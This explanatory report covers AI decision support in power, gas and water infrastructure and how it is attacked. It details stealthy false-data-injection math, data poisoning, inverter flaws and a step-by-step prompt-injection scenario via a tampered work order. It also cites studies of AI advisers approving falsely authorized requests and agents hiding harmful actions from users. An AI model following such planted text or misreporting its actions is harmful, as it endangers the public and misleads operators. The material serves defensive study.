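# AI advice in pipelines, power grids and water systems: cybersecurity risks and physical safeguards

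## How infrastructure is controlled and where AI advice enters

Pipelines, power grids and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and bills. The companies and public bodies that run this infrastructure have started to use artificial intelligence to suggest how to operate the equipment, for example what pressure a gas main should hold or which power line to take out of service. Here, an "AI adviser" means an AI system that recommends an action on equipment but does not carry it out.

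AI advice has a physical effect only when a person or another program acts on it. Acting on bad advice can cause a burst pipe, a blackout or unsafe drinking water. The advice may be bad because of an error in the AI system, a faulty sensor, or an attacker who has altered the system's input data. Whether harm follows depends largely on the control equipment between the AI and the physical process, and much of that equipment is older than the AI. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the usual service life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office IT.

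### The control loop

The basic unit of all this equipment is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure or flow, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, then physically makes the correction, a step called actuation. The sensor measures the result and the cycle repeats, at intervals that range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer.

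Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next correction. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, and in manual mode, a person makes all the adjustments.

The running example is an invented waterworks that treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the water it sends out. Two milligrams per litre is two grams per cubic metre, so a dose of that size takes 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, or a little over 800 grams an hour. A flow meter measures the water passing through, and a PLC adjusts the dosing pump to match. Further along, an analyser measures how much chlorine remains in the water. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter, and that loss varies with the weather and the water source, so someone has to keep choosing a new dose that will leave 2 milligrams per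 litre at the outlet. An AI adviser proposes the dose based on the flow, the water temperature and recent chlorine readings.

Chlorine dosing uses two control loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the PLC keeps the pump at the dose it has received as its setpoint. The outer loop chooses that setpoint based on the chlorine in the finished water. NIST describes such nested loops as an ordinary feature of OT. The adviser is part of the outer loop, so the PLC can work perfectly and still deliver the wrong amount of chlorine if the setpoint is bad.

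Operators usually monitor and control equipment from a distance through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from remote sites, displays them in a control centre and carries commands back. A SCADA server typically polls each site for new data at fixed intervals; NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds. An operator can use the screen that shows the readings to change a setpoint or open a breaker many kilometres away. Plants on a single site, such as power stations and water treatment works, often use a distributed control system instead, which does much the same job over short distances. An archive called a historian stores the readings, making it a natural source of data for training an AI model on the plant's past behaviour.

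Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors and actuators. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit.

The three kinds of infrastructure also depend on one another. NIST describes a case in which a grid operator loses the microwave link that its SCADA system uses. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, the resulting imbalance spreads, and the blackout can stop water treatment and pipeline transport.

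### Where AI sits in the layers

Engineers often arrange these components in the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical equipment at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show where AI appears. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The last column of the table below adds the invented waterworks.

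| Level | What it contains | AI uses that CISA lists | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Flow meter, chlorine analyser, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | The PLC that drives the pump |
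| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens | Models that warn of early equipment trouble | The operator's screen |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archive, site management systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Data archive, AI adviser |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Workflow tools, including language models; joint analysis of OT and office data | Purchasing, billing, planning |

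Two kinds of AI are relevant here. Predictive machine-learning models learn from past measurements to estimate a quantity, such as the date a pump will fail. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in and produce text. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the operator has exported from the OT network.

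The table in the guidance lists typical places where AI is or could be used, but gives no figures for how common those uses are. The boundaries between levels are also less firm than they look in a diagram, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A system's level describes where it runs, not how much it can do. If an operator types in a dose suggested by a language model on an office computer, the pump responds exactly as it would if the same dose had come from a level 3 system.

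### Degrees of authority

How much an AI system can do is easiest to see at the waterworks, where the same model could have any of five degrees of authority:

- It displays. The screen shows a forecast of how much chlorine the water will consume, and the operator draws the conclusion.
- It recommends. The screen shows a proposed dose, which the operator may enter by hand or ignore.
- It acts after approval. The operator presses a button and the software sends the new setpoint to the PLC.
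- It acts unless vetoed. The software announces the change and makes it after a set delay, unless the operator cancels it.
- It acts alone. The software sends each new dose straight to the PLC.

An AI has direct control when its output changes equipment settings without a person approving each change. This includes AI that acts unless vetoed and AI that acts alone. An AI adviser in the strict sense only displays information or recommends actions. AI that acts after approval is harder to classify, because a person still decides but the software has a working connection to the equipment even when no one has approved a change.

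Published schemes classify AI's role in control differently. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) distinguish three modes: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making in which both the person and the AI may act, and full AI-based control, in which the operator directs a set of autonomous functions. They say no single division of work suits every setting. CISA distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's normal change-approval procedure, from active systems, which influence control directly.

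### Advisers in use

The clearest example comes from power grids. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool helps operators avoid congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can and which may set off a chain of failures. It gives them several plans for the next 24 hours and compares the plans' advantages and disadvantages in terms of the grid's security limits and how complicated each plan is to carry out. Operators choose a plan and do the switching themselves.

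The tool deliberately offers several plans, because a single recommendation that operators can only accept or reject tends to make them rely on the tool too much or too little. A set of options leaves more room for their own expertise. There is little evidence that this works in practice. Jan Viebahn of the grid operator TenneT co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one that presented GridOptions, so the account comes partly from inside the project. The paper reports no figures on how often operators follow the plans, and it lists measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability as future work.

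Language models are at an earlier stage. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained one to propose which extra lines to open after a utility has cut power to part of its network to prevent wildfires. Before any proposal is used, software checks that it has the right form, names only available lines and stays within a limit, which was three lines in the experiments. The tests used a simulated network with 118 connection points. Before this training, the standard power-flow calculation found no solution for the network resulting from the model's proposals in half of the scenarios. Training cut that share to below 10%. A small conventional neural network trained on the same data did even better on this measure, so the case for using a language model here depends on its other qualities, such as the ability to work from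 a written description.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant that answers an operator's questions by running analysis tools on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model fed with operational measurements. If a request would change the state of the system or send out a notification, the software waits for the operator to approve that particular action. The assistant is a research prototype, but it puts a language model in the control room, at a much lower network level than the business networks where CISA placed such models nine months earlier.

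Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has documented a planning tool for gas pipelines. The *FastPress* project ran from March to November 2024, cost £600,000 and aimed to let analysts quickly assess many day-to-day situations on the national gas transmission network. Its successor, *FastPress Alpha+*, started in April 2025 and was due to end that October. It aimed to produce software that helps analysts configure the network to keep pressure sufficient. Its users are network planners, who have more time to question an answer than an operator does during a shift.

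AI advice also enters through maintenance. In *Smith says Alberta is looking to Saudi Aramco’s AI technology*, a September 2026 report in the Canadian news outlet Western Standard, Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, says the Saudi oil company Aramco collects more than ten million corrosion readings a year from about 20,000 pipeline segments and uses AI to recommend preventive work. She says the AI also predicts where water will build up, so that engineers can inject a corrosion inhibitor or send a cleaning and inspection device through the pipe before the wall thins. Smith was promoting the technology to an industry conference, and her figures describe its scale but not how often its predictions are right.

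Other pipeline software already acts by itself, such as the closed-loop system that the vendor CruxOCM (2026) reports running for an unnamed client. A single product can also offer both advice and control. Atmos' *Empowering pipeline operators with AI‑driven simulations* presents a language model, coupled to a hydraulic simulation, that recommends actions to the control room and can also provide setpoints for fully autonomous control. How much authority such a system has therefore depends on how the plant has connected it.

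For water, this report has to use an invented waterworks in place of a documented one. There is also no good figure for how common AI advisers are across the three sectors. The nearest thing to an estimate is a judgement by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 that the deployment of AI-based decision support in transmission control rooms was "still in its infancy".

### From measurement to physical effect

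In every one of these systems, advice reaches the equipment along the same chain. At the waterworks it runs as follows:

1. Measurements: the flow meter, thermometer and chlorine analyser send their readings to SCADA and the data archive.
2. Model: the AI adviser calculates which dose should leave 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the outlet.
3. Recommendation: the proposed dose appears on the operator's screen.
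4. Approval: the operator accepts the dose, changes it or turns it down.
5. Command: the new setpoint goes to the PLC.
6. Physical effect: the pump changes speed, and the water that leaves the works contains more chlorine or less.

Direct control removes the operator's approval but leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. The chain is also a feedback loop, because the analyser that measures the effect supplies the adviser's next input. If the analyser reads too low, the adviser proposes more chlorine, the operator sees a low reading that seems to justify the increase, and the same error then hides the overdose.

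## False measurements that lead to wrong recommendations

An AI adviser that works as designed can still recommend something harmful, because it relies entirely on measurements of the plant, and these can be wrong. Testing the software on correct data would not reveal this problem. For example, if the chlorine target at a waterworks is 2 milligrams per litre and the analyser reads 0.5 too low, an operator who follows the adviser will raise the dose until the screen shows 2, when the water actually contains 2.5.

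An operator with only one meter cannot tell whether its reading is false, because there is nothing to compare it with. Most networks have more meters than they need, though, and the readings must obey physical laws. For example, the water flowing into a junction must equal the water flowing out. Grid operators routinely use the extra readings to test whether the measurements are consistent. This test is good at catching broken meters, but an attacker who knows how the network is connected can get past it.

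### State estimation and the residual test

A state estimate describes a network's present condition and is computed by fitting a model to many imperfect measurements. Grid control room staff use it to work out which equipment failures would cause trouble and how they could respond. An AI adviser that starts from the same estimate will base its advice on any errors in it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual calculation. In its simplest form, the measurements follow the equation

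z = Hx + e

Here x lists the unknown quantities that describe the network, z lists the meter readings and e lists the measurement errors. The matrix H gives the readings that perfect meters would show for a given x. For a power grid, H depends on which points the lines connect and on their electrical properties. There are normally more readings (m) than unknowns (n), so no choice of x fits all the readings exactly.

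The software therefore uses least squares to find the best fit, x̂, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings, z, and the fitted readings, Hx̂. More accurate meters get more weight. If all the meters are equally accurate, x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.

The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residual. Its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the length exceeds a threshold, τ, the software flags the measurements as bad. Untampered meters also disagree a little, so a low threshold causes false alarms. When meter errors follow the normal distribution, the operator can calculate the τ for any chosen false-alarm rate, such as 1%.

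In a simple hypothetical example of the test, two pipes join, and three equally accurate meters measure the flow in the first pipe, the flow in the second and the total.

| Readings (pipe 1, pipe 2, total) | Best-fitting flows (pipe 1, pipe 2) | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 0 |
| 15, 20, 30 | 13.3, 18.3 | 5/√3, about 2.9 |
| 15, 20, 35 | 15, 20 | 0 |

In the second row, someone has raised only the first reading. The two pipes now appear to carry 35 while the total reads 30, a mismatch of 5. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly, so every meter differs from its fitted value by 5/3, and the length of the residual is √(3 × (5/3)²) = 5/√3, or about 2.9. If a typical meter error is 1 unit, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 2.6, so the software raises the alarm. It can't identify the wrong meter, because all three differ from the fit by the same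 amount.

The test also has to tolerate small errors, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance. Raising the first reading by 4 instead of 5 leaves a residual of 2.3, below the threshold, but moves the estimated flow in the first pipe by 2.7. Liu and colleagues call such attacks "generalized" false data injection.

### Errors that leave no residual

The third row is more serious. The attacker has raised the first reading and the total by the same amount, so the residual is zero and the software accepts a flow of 15 in a pipe that carries 10.

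Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) first showed that the same thing can happen in any network that follows the equation above. Call the attacker's changes to the readings a. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the residual the operator would have seen without the attack. If the true readings pass the test, the altered ones also pass, however large c is. In the pipe example, c is 5 for the first pipe and 0 for the second, which changes the three meter readings by 5, 0 and 5.

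The attack works because Hc is the change the meters would show if the network's state really had moved by c. The residual test checks whether the readings are consistent with one another, and the altered readings are, so a stricter threshold doesn't help. Engineers had already developed methods to find several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that those methods first used the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong.

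### What the attacker must know and control

False data injection is harder in practice than in theory. First, the attacker has to know how the network is connected at that moment. Grid connections change often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has an up-to-date record of them. Second, the attacker has to change the right readings together, either at the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or on their way to the estimation software.

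Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a set of changes that leaves the residual unchanged. The pipe example has three readings and two unknowns, so an attacker needs two meters, and any two will do. In a large grid, far fewer than m − n may be enough, because a change at one point mainly affects the meters around it. In simulations of a standard test network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to change one chosen quantity to a chosen value.

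These simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues also note that experienced operators might spot something odd. Operators are less likely to do so if they see the adviser's recommendation but not the readings behind it.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested a newer version of the attack with nonlinear power-flow equations on a local distribution grid with a lot of solar power. Such grids have few meters, so the operator fills the gaps with demand forecasts and with the output that solar installations report, often through their manufacturers' cloud services. The operator has little other data to check those reports against. In Xia's network, 1% of any change to a typical solar output report showed up in that report's own residual, compared with a third for a meter reading in the pipe example.

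One simulation used a power network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Grid operators sometimes cap solar output to keep the local voltage from rising too high, and each test case was a request to lift some of those caps. An action gate, software outside the AI that releases or refuses a proposed action, predicted whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value. The gate would have refused 99% of the unsafe requests with true data, but it approved 95% of those requests after an attacker falsified the solar reports. In a typical attack, no reported voltage changed by more than about half a percent.

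The attacker in that test was unusually powerful. It knew the operator's full model and measurements and controlled what every solar installation reported. When the attacker controlled only the two to five installations requesting more output, the gate approved 39% of the unsafe requests. Xia also placed every request close to the voltage limit, so even the unsafe ones would have exceeded it by at most about 1.5% of the nominal voltage. The results describe difficult cases on one simulated network, and the share for everyday requests would probably be lower. Readings from independent household meters cut the approvals to about 3%.

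### Inputs that mislead learned models

Many AI advisers rely on forecasts that a machine-learning model makes from past data. An attacker doesn't need to know H to mislead such a model. The model's output depends strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, and a small change to a sensitive input can change the forecast a lot.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines this problem as it occurs in the hours after a blackout. Operators restore the network in stages and need to know how much power each area will draw when they reconnect it. Demand is often higher than usual just after an outage (an effect called cold load pickup). If a forecast is too low, the local generators may be unable to supply the next area to be reconnected.

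The attack in the study changed only weather data, which forecasting models use to predict demand. Utilities often get these data from outside services, over connections that may lack strong protection against tampering. The attacker altered a few of the most influential values and kept each change within a fixed limit. The study covered two versions of the attack, one in which the attacker knew the forecasting model completely and one in which the attacker could only send it inputs and see the resulting forecasts.

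Chao and colleagues then used the false forecast to draw up a restoration plan and checked the plan against the true demand on a simulated network with 123 connection points. The changes substantially increased the forecasting error and made some stages of the plan impossible to carry out, either because supply and demand didn't balance or because generators would have had to change their output too quickly. Some critical customers could have stayed without power. Earlier research had shown that false weather data could cause large forecasting errors and costly mistakes in scheduling generators, but tracing the errors through to a restoration plan is newer.

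The attacker still faces a trade-off, since bigger changes do more damage but are easier to see. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examined this trade-off for factories that shift their electricity use to cheaper hours based on a price forecast. Attacks that pushed the forecast away from its original value caused errors two to three times as large as those from attacks that aimed for a particular false price pattern. In both cases, the errors grew with the attack rate, the setting that controls the strength of the tampering. According to the study, the attacks can remain stealthy up to a rate of 0.1. It bases that limit on how visible the changes are in the input data, so a utility's detection software might do better or worse.

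Some plants use an anomaly detector, a model that learns how the plant's readings normally move together and raises an alarm when the actual readings stray too far from the expected ones. This is much like the residual test, with a learned pattern in place of H, and it has a similar weakness because false readings that fit the pattern cause no alarm. If an attacker at the waterworks replaced today's chlorine readings with those from an ordinary day last week, the detector might not raise an alarm. Researchers can try attacks on real pumps and sensors at experimental plants, such as the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, but a good result there covers only the attacks they thought to try.

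### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the past data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. The model can then give wrong recommendations even when the live readings are accurate, so checking the sensors won't reveal the problem.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulated attacks on the data used to forecast electricity demand. In one form of the attack, the attacker randomly selects a share of the historical demand values and raises each by a certain percentage. A model fitted to the altered data overestimates demand, and the utility may pay for generation it doesn't need. Lowering the values makes the model underestimate demand, which can leave too little power available and could lead to a blackout.

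Suppose an attacker raises 30% of the values in the historical demand data by 50% (both numbers are invented). Average demand in that data rises by 15%, and an ordinary regression model trained on it will consistently tend to forecast about 15% too much. No single day looks especially strange, because the model's baseline now includes the error.

The study used a standard linear regression model, which is simpler than the neural networks in many recent forecasting tools. It supports the idea that corrupted historical data can bias forecasts, but the size of the effect may differ for other models. Its main purpose was to test a fitting method that gives less weight to suspicious values. Such methods work best when most of the data are sound.

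CISA warns that data can be poisoned by accident as well as on purpose, and adds that plants often struggle to collect good data on rare, dangerous situations. A waterworks may have years of readings from normal days but almost none from a flood. Its historian, the database that stores these readings, is also a convenient target for attackers because it holds in one place data they would otherwise have to collect from many sensors.

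### Drift and outdated records

Measurements and models also go wrong without an attack. A sensor that slowly loses accuracy has the same effect as an attacker who changes its reading a little each week. The 2018 Merrimack Valley gas accident in Massachusetts involved no attacker or AI, but false measurements still caused physical harm because pressure regulators responded to sensors on a disconnected main.

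Model drift can lead to wrong recommendations even when the sensors are accurate, because conditions have changed since the model was trained. CISA's guidance lists changes to the production process as one cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that the waterworks' training data come from years in which the water used up 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre before it reached the outlet. The adviser learns to recommend a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre to leave 2. If the works then switches to a reservoir whose water uses up 1 milligram per litre, the same dose leaves only 1.5.

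Operators can recover more quickly when the model has drifted than when the analyser has. If the model has drifted but the analyser is accurate, the screen shows 1.5 and the operator can see that the recommendation was too low. If the analyser has drifted, the screen shows a false reading that appears to support the wrong recommendation. CISA recommends that utilities keep checking AI models for accuracy and train staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as separate temperature or voltage sensors and what staff can see, hear or smell. The guidance gives no figures for how often drift causes bad recommendations in working plants.

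In Xia's simulation, ordinary mistakes in a utility's records could lead the action gate to approve unsafe requests, even without an attacker. A distribution grid usually carries power on three separate phases, and utilities sometimes record a customer on the wrong one. When a solar installation was listed on the wrong phase, the gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. It approved 24% when the records understated a line's impedance, which is its opposition to the flow of current. The residual tests detected large mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. The gate then approved no unsafe requests, but it also refused every safe one, so operators would have had to correct the records before using it normally again.

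### How exposed the measurements are

How easily an attacker could falsify a measurement depends on where it comes from. Readings sent from a guarded substation over the utility's own network are relatively hard to falsify. Weather data from an outside service are easier to falsify, and so are readings that pass through equipment in people's homes and a manufacturer's cloud service. As rooftop solar has grown, more of the grid's measurements have come through such home equipment and cloud services.

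*SUN:DOWN*, a March 2025 report by the US security company Forescout, examined six of the ten largest makers of solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. It found 46 new vulnerabilities in inverter equipment and cloud platforms from three of them: 30 at Growatt, 15 at Sungrow and one at SMA. The researchers found no significant problems at Huawei, Ginlong Solis or GoodWe, but they spent limited time on each company and caution that this does not prove those three are more secure.

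Several of the Sungrow flaws affected measurements. The company's Android app and cloud service exchanged device data using fixed login details built into the software. The communication unit attached to the inverter also contained fixed login details, which would have let an attacker impersonate the server it reported to. CISA's *Sungrow iSolarCloud Android App WiNet Firmware* warns that attackers could have read and possibly modified sensitive information.

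Other flaws affected more than measurements. At Growatt, an attacker could have taken over customers' accounts through the cloud service and then switched their inverters on or off. Earlier research estimated that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 gigawatts to push the European grid's frequency down to 49 hertz, the point at which operators must start to disconnect customers. Europe has around 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so Forescout calculates that the attacker would need less than 2% of it. This share applies only when the inverters are running at full output. The attacker would need more of them on a cloudy day, and the attack wouldn't work at night. Forescout also says that the cloud flaws alone don't automatically give an attacker full control of the inverters.

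All three manufacturers have fixed the problems, according to Forescout (2025). When CISA published *Growatt Cloud Applications* in April 2025, it had received no reports of public exploitation of the Growatt flaws. The disclosure is evidence that attackers could have reached these systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used them to change a measurement.

Reversemode (2026), a security research site, later reported vulnerabilities in inverters from the European manufacturers Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer. It estimates that tens of thousands of inverters are affected, with a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts. The average would be roughly a megawatt per inverter, far more than a household inverter handles, so large solar plants may also be exposed.

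The weak points also tend to be in the equipment that carries measurements. In Forescout's review of 93 older solar vulnerabilities, 38% affected monitoring devices and 25% affected cloud services, while only 15% affected the inverters directly.

Forescout describes three attacks on this kind of equipment, but it doesn't mention falsified readings in any of them, and none involved an AI adviser. In March 2019, attackers repeatedly restarted a firewall at a US power company over 12 hours. The company lost the ability to monitor 500 megawatts of wind and solar generation, though the generators kept running. In 2024, attackers took control of 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan, apparently for purposes other than disrupting power. That September, a group called Just Evil used stolen login details to access the solar monitoring accounts of 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis,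 including two hospitals.

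## Planted instructions and errors in language-model assistants

Both text and measurements can mislead a language-model assistant. It works from alarms, operating procedures, work orders and maintenance tickets, and people outside the control room write some of that text. An attacker who can edit a work order may be able to change the assistant's recommendation without tampering with a sensor. The assistant can also make mistakes without any tampering.

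### What a control-room assistant does

Mylonas and colleagues built a research prototype of a language-model assistant for the Greek transmission network. An operator types a question, such as how heavily the lines were loaded at a certain hour. The model chooses one of nine tools, such as a search of past measurements or a power-flow simulation, and fills in the details the tool needs. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the tool and returns a summary. The model then picks another tool or writes a reply. In the reply, it refers to each result by a label, which the software replaces with the actual number.

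None of the nine tools operates equipment. Other assistants go further and draft actions. For example, the model that Chehade and Zhu trained lists power lines to open. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes how a single assistant could summarize alarms, query the grid's management software and prepare a switching request.

### Why the model confuses instructions with data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the operator's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications cannot reliably keep instructions separate from data within that stream. Developers can label a passage as untrusted, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect such labels and may still follow instructions in the passage.

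In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The assistant can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because an operating procedure consists of instructions it is supposed to use.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a contractor may specify in a work order which breaker needs repair, but shouldn't decide whether the grid can do without that breaker today. This definition is broader than the usual one because it covers false statements and invented rules as well as commands.

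### From a work order to an unsafe proposal

Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an assistant to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. Suppose three identical lines bring 240 megawatts into a town, 80 on each, and each line can safely carry 100 (the numbers are invented). The attack could then proceed as follows:

1. An attacker with access to a contractor's account changes a work order so that it asks for one of the lines to be opened.
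2. The assistant retrieves the order along with the day's other jobs.
3. The model treats the request as part of the job and drafts a switching step.
4. The software confirms that the line exists and that the command has the right format.
5. The operator sees a proposal that matches the work order.

If the operator opens the line, the other two must carry 120 megawatts each, which is 20% too much. Protective equipment may then disconnect them too, which would cut off the town's supply.

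The same proposal could appear without an attacker, for example through hallucination, in which a model states something that has no basis in its data. If the load readings were missing and the model made up a figure of 50 megawatts per line, opening one line would seem safe because the other two would carry only 75 megawatts each.

The model could also have correct readings and write a valid command but fail to predict where the power would go. Rafy calls this "action blindness". Checking the source of every number would catch the hallucination but not the tampered order, and a filter for planted text would not catch action blindness. An action gate that calculates the resulting flows could stop the proposal in all three cases if its own data are correct.

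### Error rates without an attacker

Mylonas and colleagues ran their assistant five times on each of 118 tasks, and it succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs. In the 310 runs on ordinary questions about the grid, it made 11 wrong choices of data or settings. Five times it retrieved a similar but incorrect data series, such as solar output instead of wind. It also chose the wrong date or hour five times and got the number of notifications wrong once.

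Those 11 answers gave genuine figures, but for a different question from the one asked. Each reply shows the source and time of its figures, so an operator could notice the mistake, but the researchers have not yet tested whether operators do.

The software around the model prevented many other errors. When the researchers removed it and gave the same model the raw results, only 39% of the answers that contained numbers or other final replies had numerical support from the data. The model made up values in all 30 runs where the data were missing. This comparison removed several protections at once, but when the researchers removed only the summaries and the final check on numbers, unsupported figures reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs.

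*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested an assistant that studies whether new equipment can connect to the grid. In 50 scenarios, the assistant parsed every request correctly but selected the right tools only 84% of the time.

The switching model from Chehade and Zhu illustrates how a command can be valid without being safe. They first trained a general-purpose language model to imitate the answers of an optimization program that used simplified power-flow equations. They then trained it on 440 pairs of switching plans, with one plan in each pair marked as better for the grid's voltage according to the full equations. The model writes its plans in a fixed vocabulary, so software can easily check their form and the power lines they name.

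Those checks don't establish whether the resulting network can work, and some plans still failed the full power-flow calculation after training. Training on voltage improved the typical result, but some scenarios had large voltage deviations. Chehade and Zhu treat the model's output as a candidate for further checks.

An average error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for grid assistants in which separate software recalculates the physics and deducts points when an assistant reports an unsafe condition as safe.

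### Attacks on a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of language models in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. Each team had five roles, including a senior operator with the final say and a safety adviser, and the same model filled all five. An attacker could pose as an outsider, a colleague or a supplier, or send messages through a compromised software assistant. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session and received a short summary of the effect after each one.

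The simulator tracked six critical safety functions. An attack counted as successful if the plant lost any of them, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the models wrote.

The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-35B, and 12.1% with Gemma 4 26B. The models were vulnerable to different attacks: fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. A system that required all four models to agree might therefore have stopped every attack in this test, though Lee and colleagues regard that as a best case.

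Attacks succeeded more often in a separate experiment that generated new messages for each of two models. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The replayed sessions may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by adapting to a particular team, although the two experiments also used different selections of attacks.

Extra safeguards had mixed results. The researchers added ten, including a two-person check for high-impact actions and a rule that operators must cite a procedure. With these safeguards, the average attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 36.4% to 38.5%.

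The safety adviser made a larger difference. With all ten safeguards on and the plant starting in its normal state, adding the adviser cut the success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority, while the GPT adviser vetoed such requests. Each percentage comes from only 72 sessions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The simulator was a simplified, text-based model of a plant, so the results are better evidence of how the models respond to pressure than of how a real reactor would behave.

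### Prompt injection against current models

More evidence comes from outside infrastructure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The tasks involved office tools, programming and using websites. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its reply.

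Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote the planted text, so they knew more than most real attackers would. But a real attacker may get many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39%.

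The tests by Zhang and colleagues more closely resemble a tampered work order. The planted text corrupts a decision within the model's existing task rather than giving it a new task. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 in a complaint, although the official record allows only $899.99. Across 90 such cases and five models, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

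Planted commands succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 18.6% for false statements about the current situation and 21.2% for invented rules. In each case, the user's request stated which record or procedure should settle the matter. A busy operator might leave that out, which could make the attacks easier.

A language model's summaries of alarms may be especially vulnerable to planted text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested planted text in computer security logs, which contain some text that attackers wrote. The model's summaries were substantially more vulnerable than its classifications or recommended fixes. Plain commands to override the original instructions were ineffective. The study used one small model, GPT-4o mini, and 200 logs per condition, so the pattern may not hold for control-room alarms or newer models.

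### What the defences achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on their 90 cases. The table shows averages for the five models, and the last column gives the share of tasks the models completed without an attack.

| Defence | Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as separate from instructions | 15.6% | 98.7% |
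| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspected planted text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full version | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and the values they accept | 15.4% | 74.9% |
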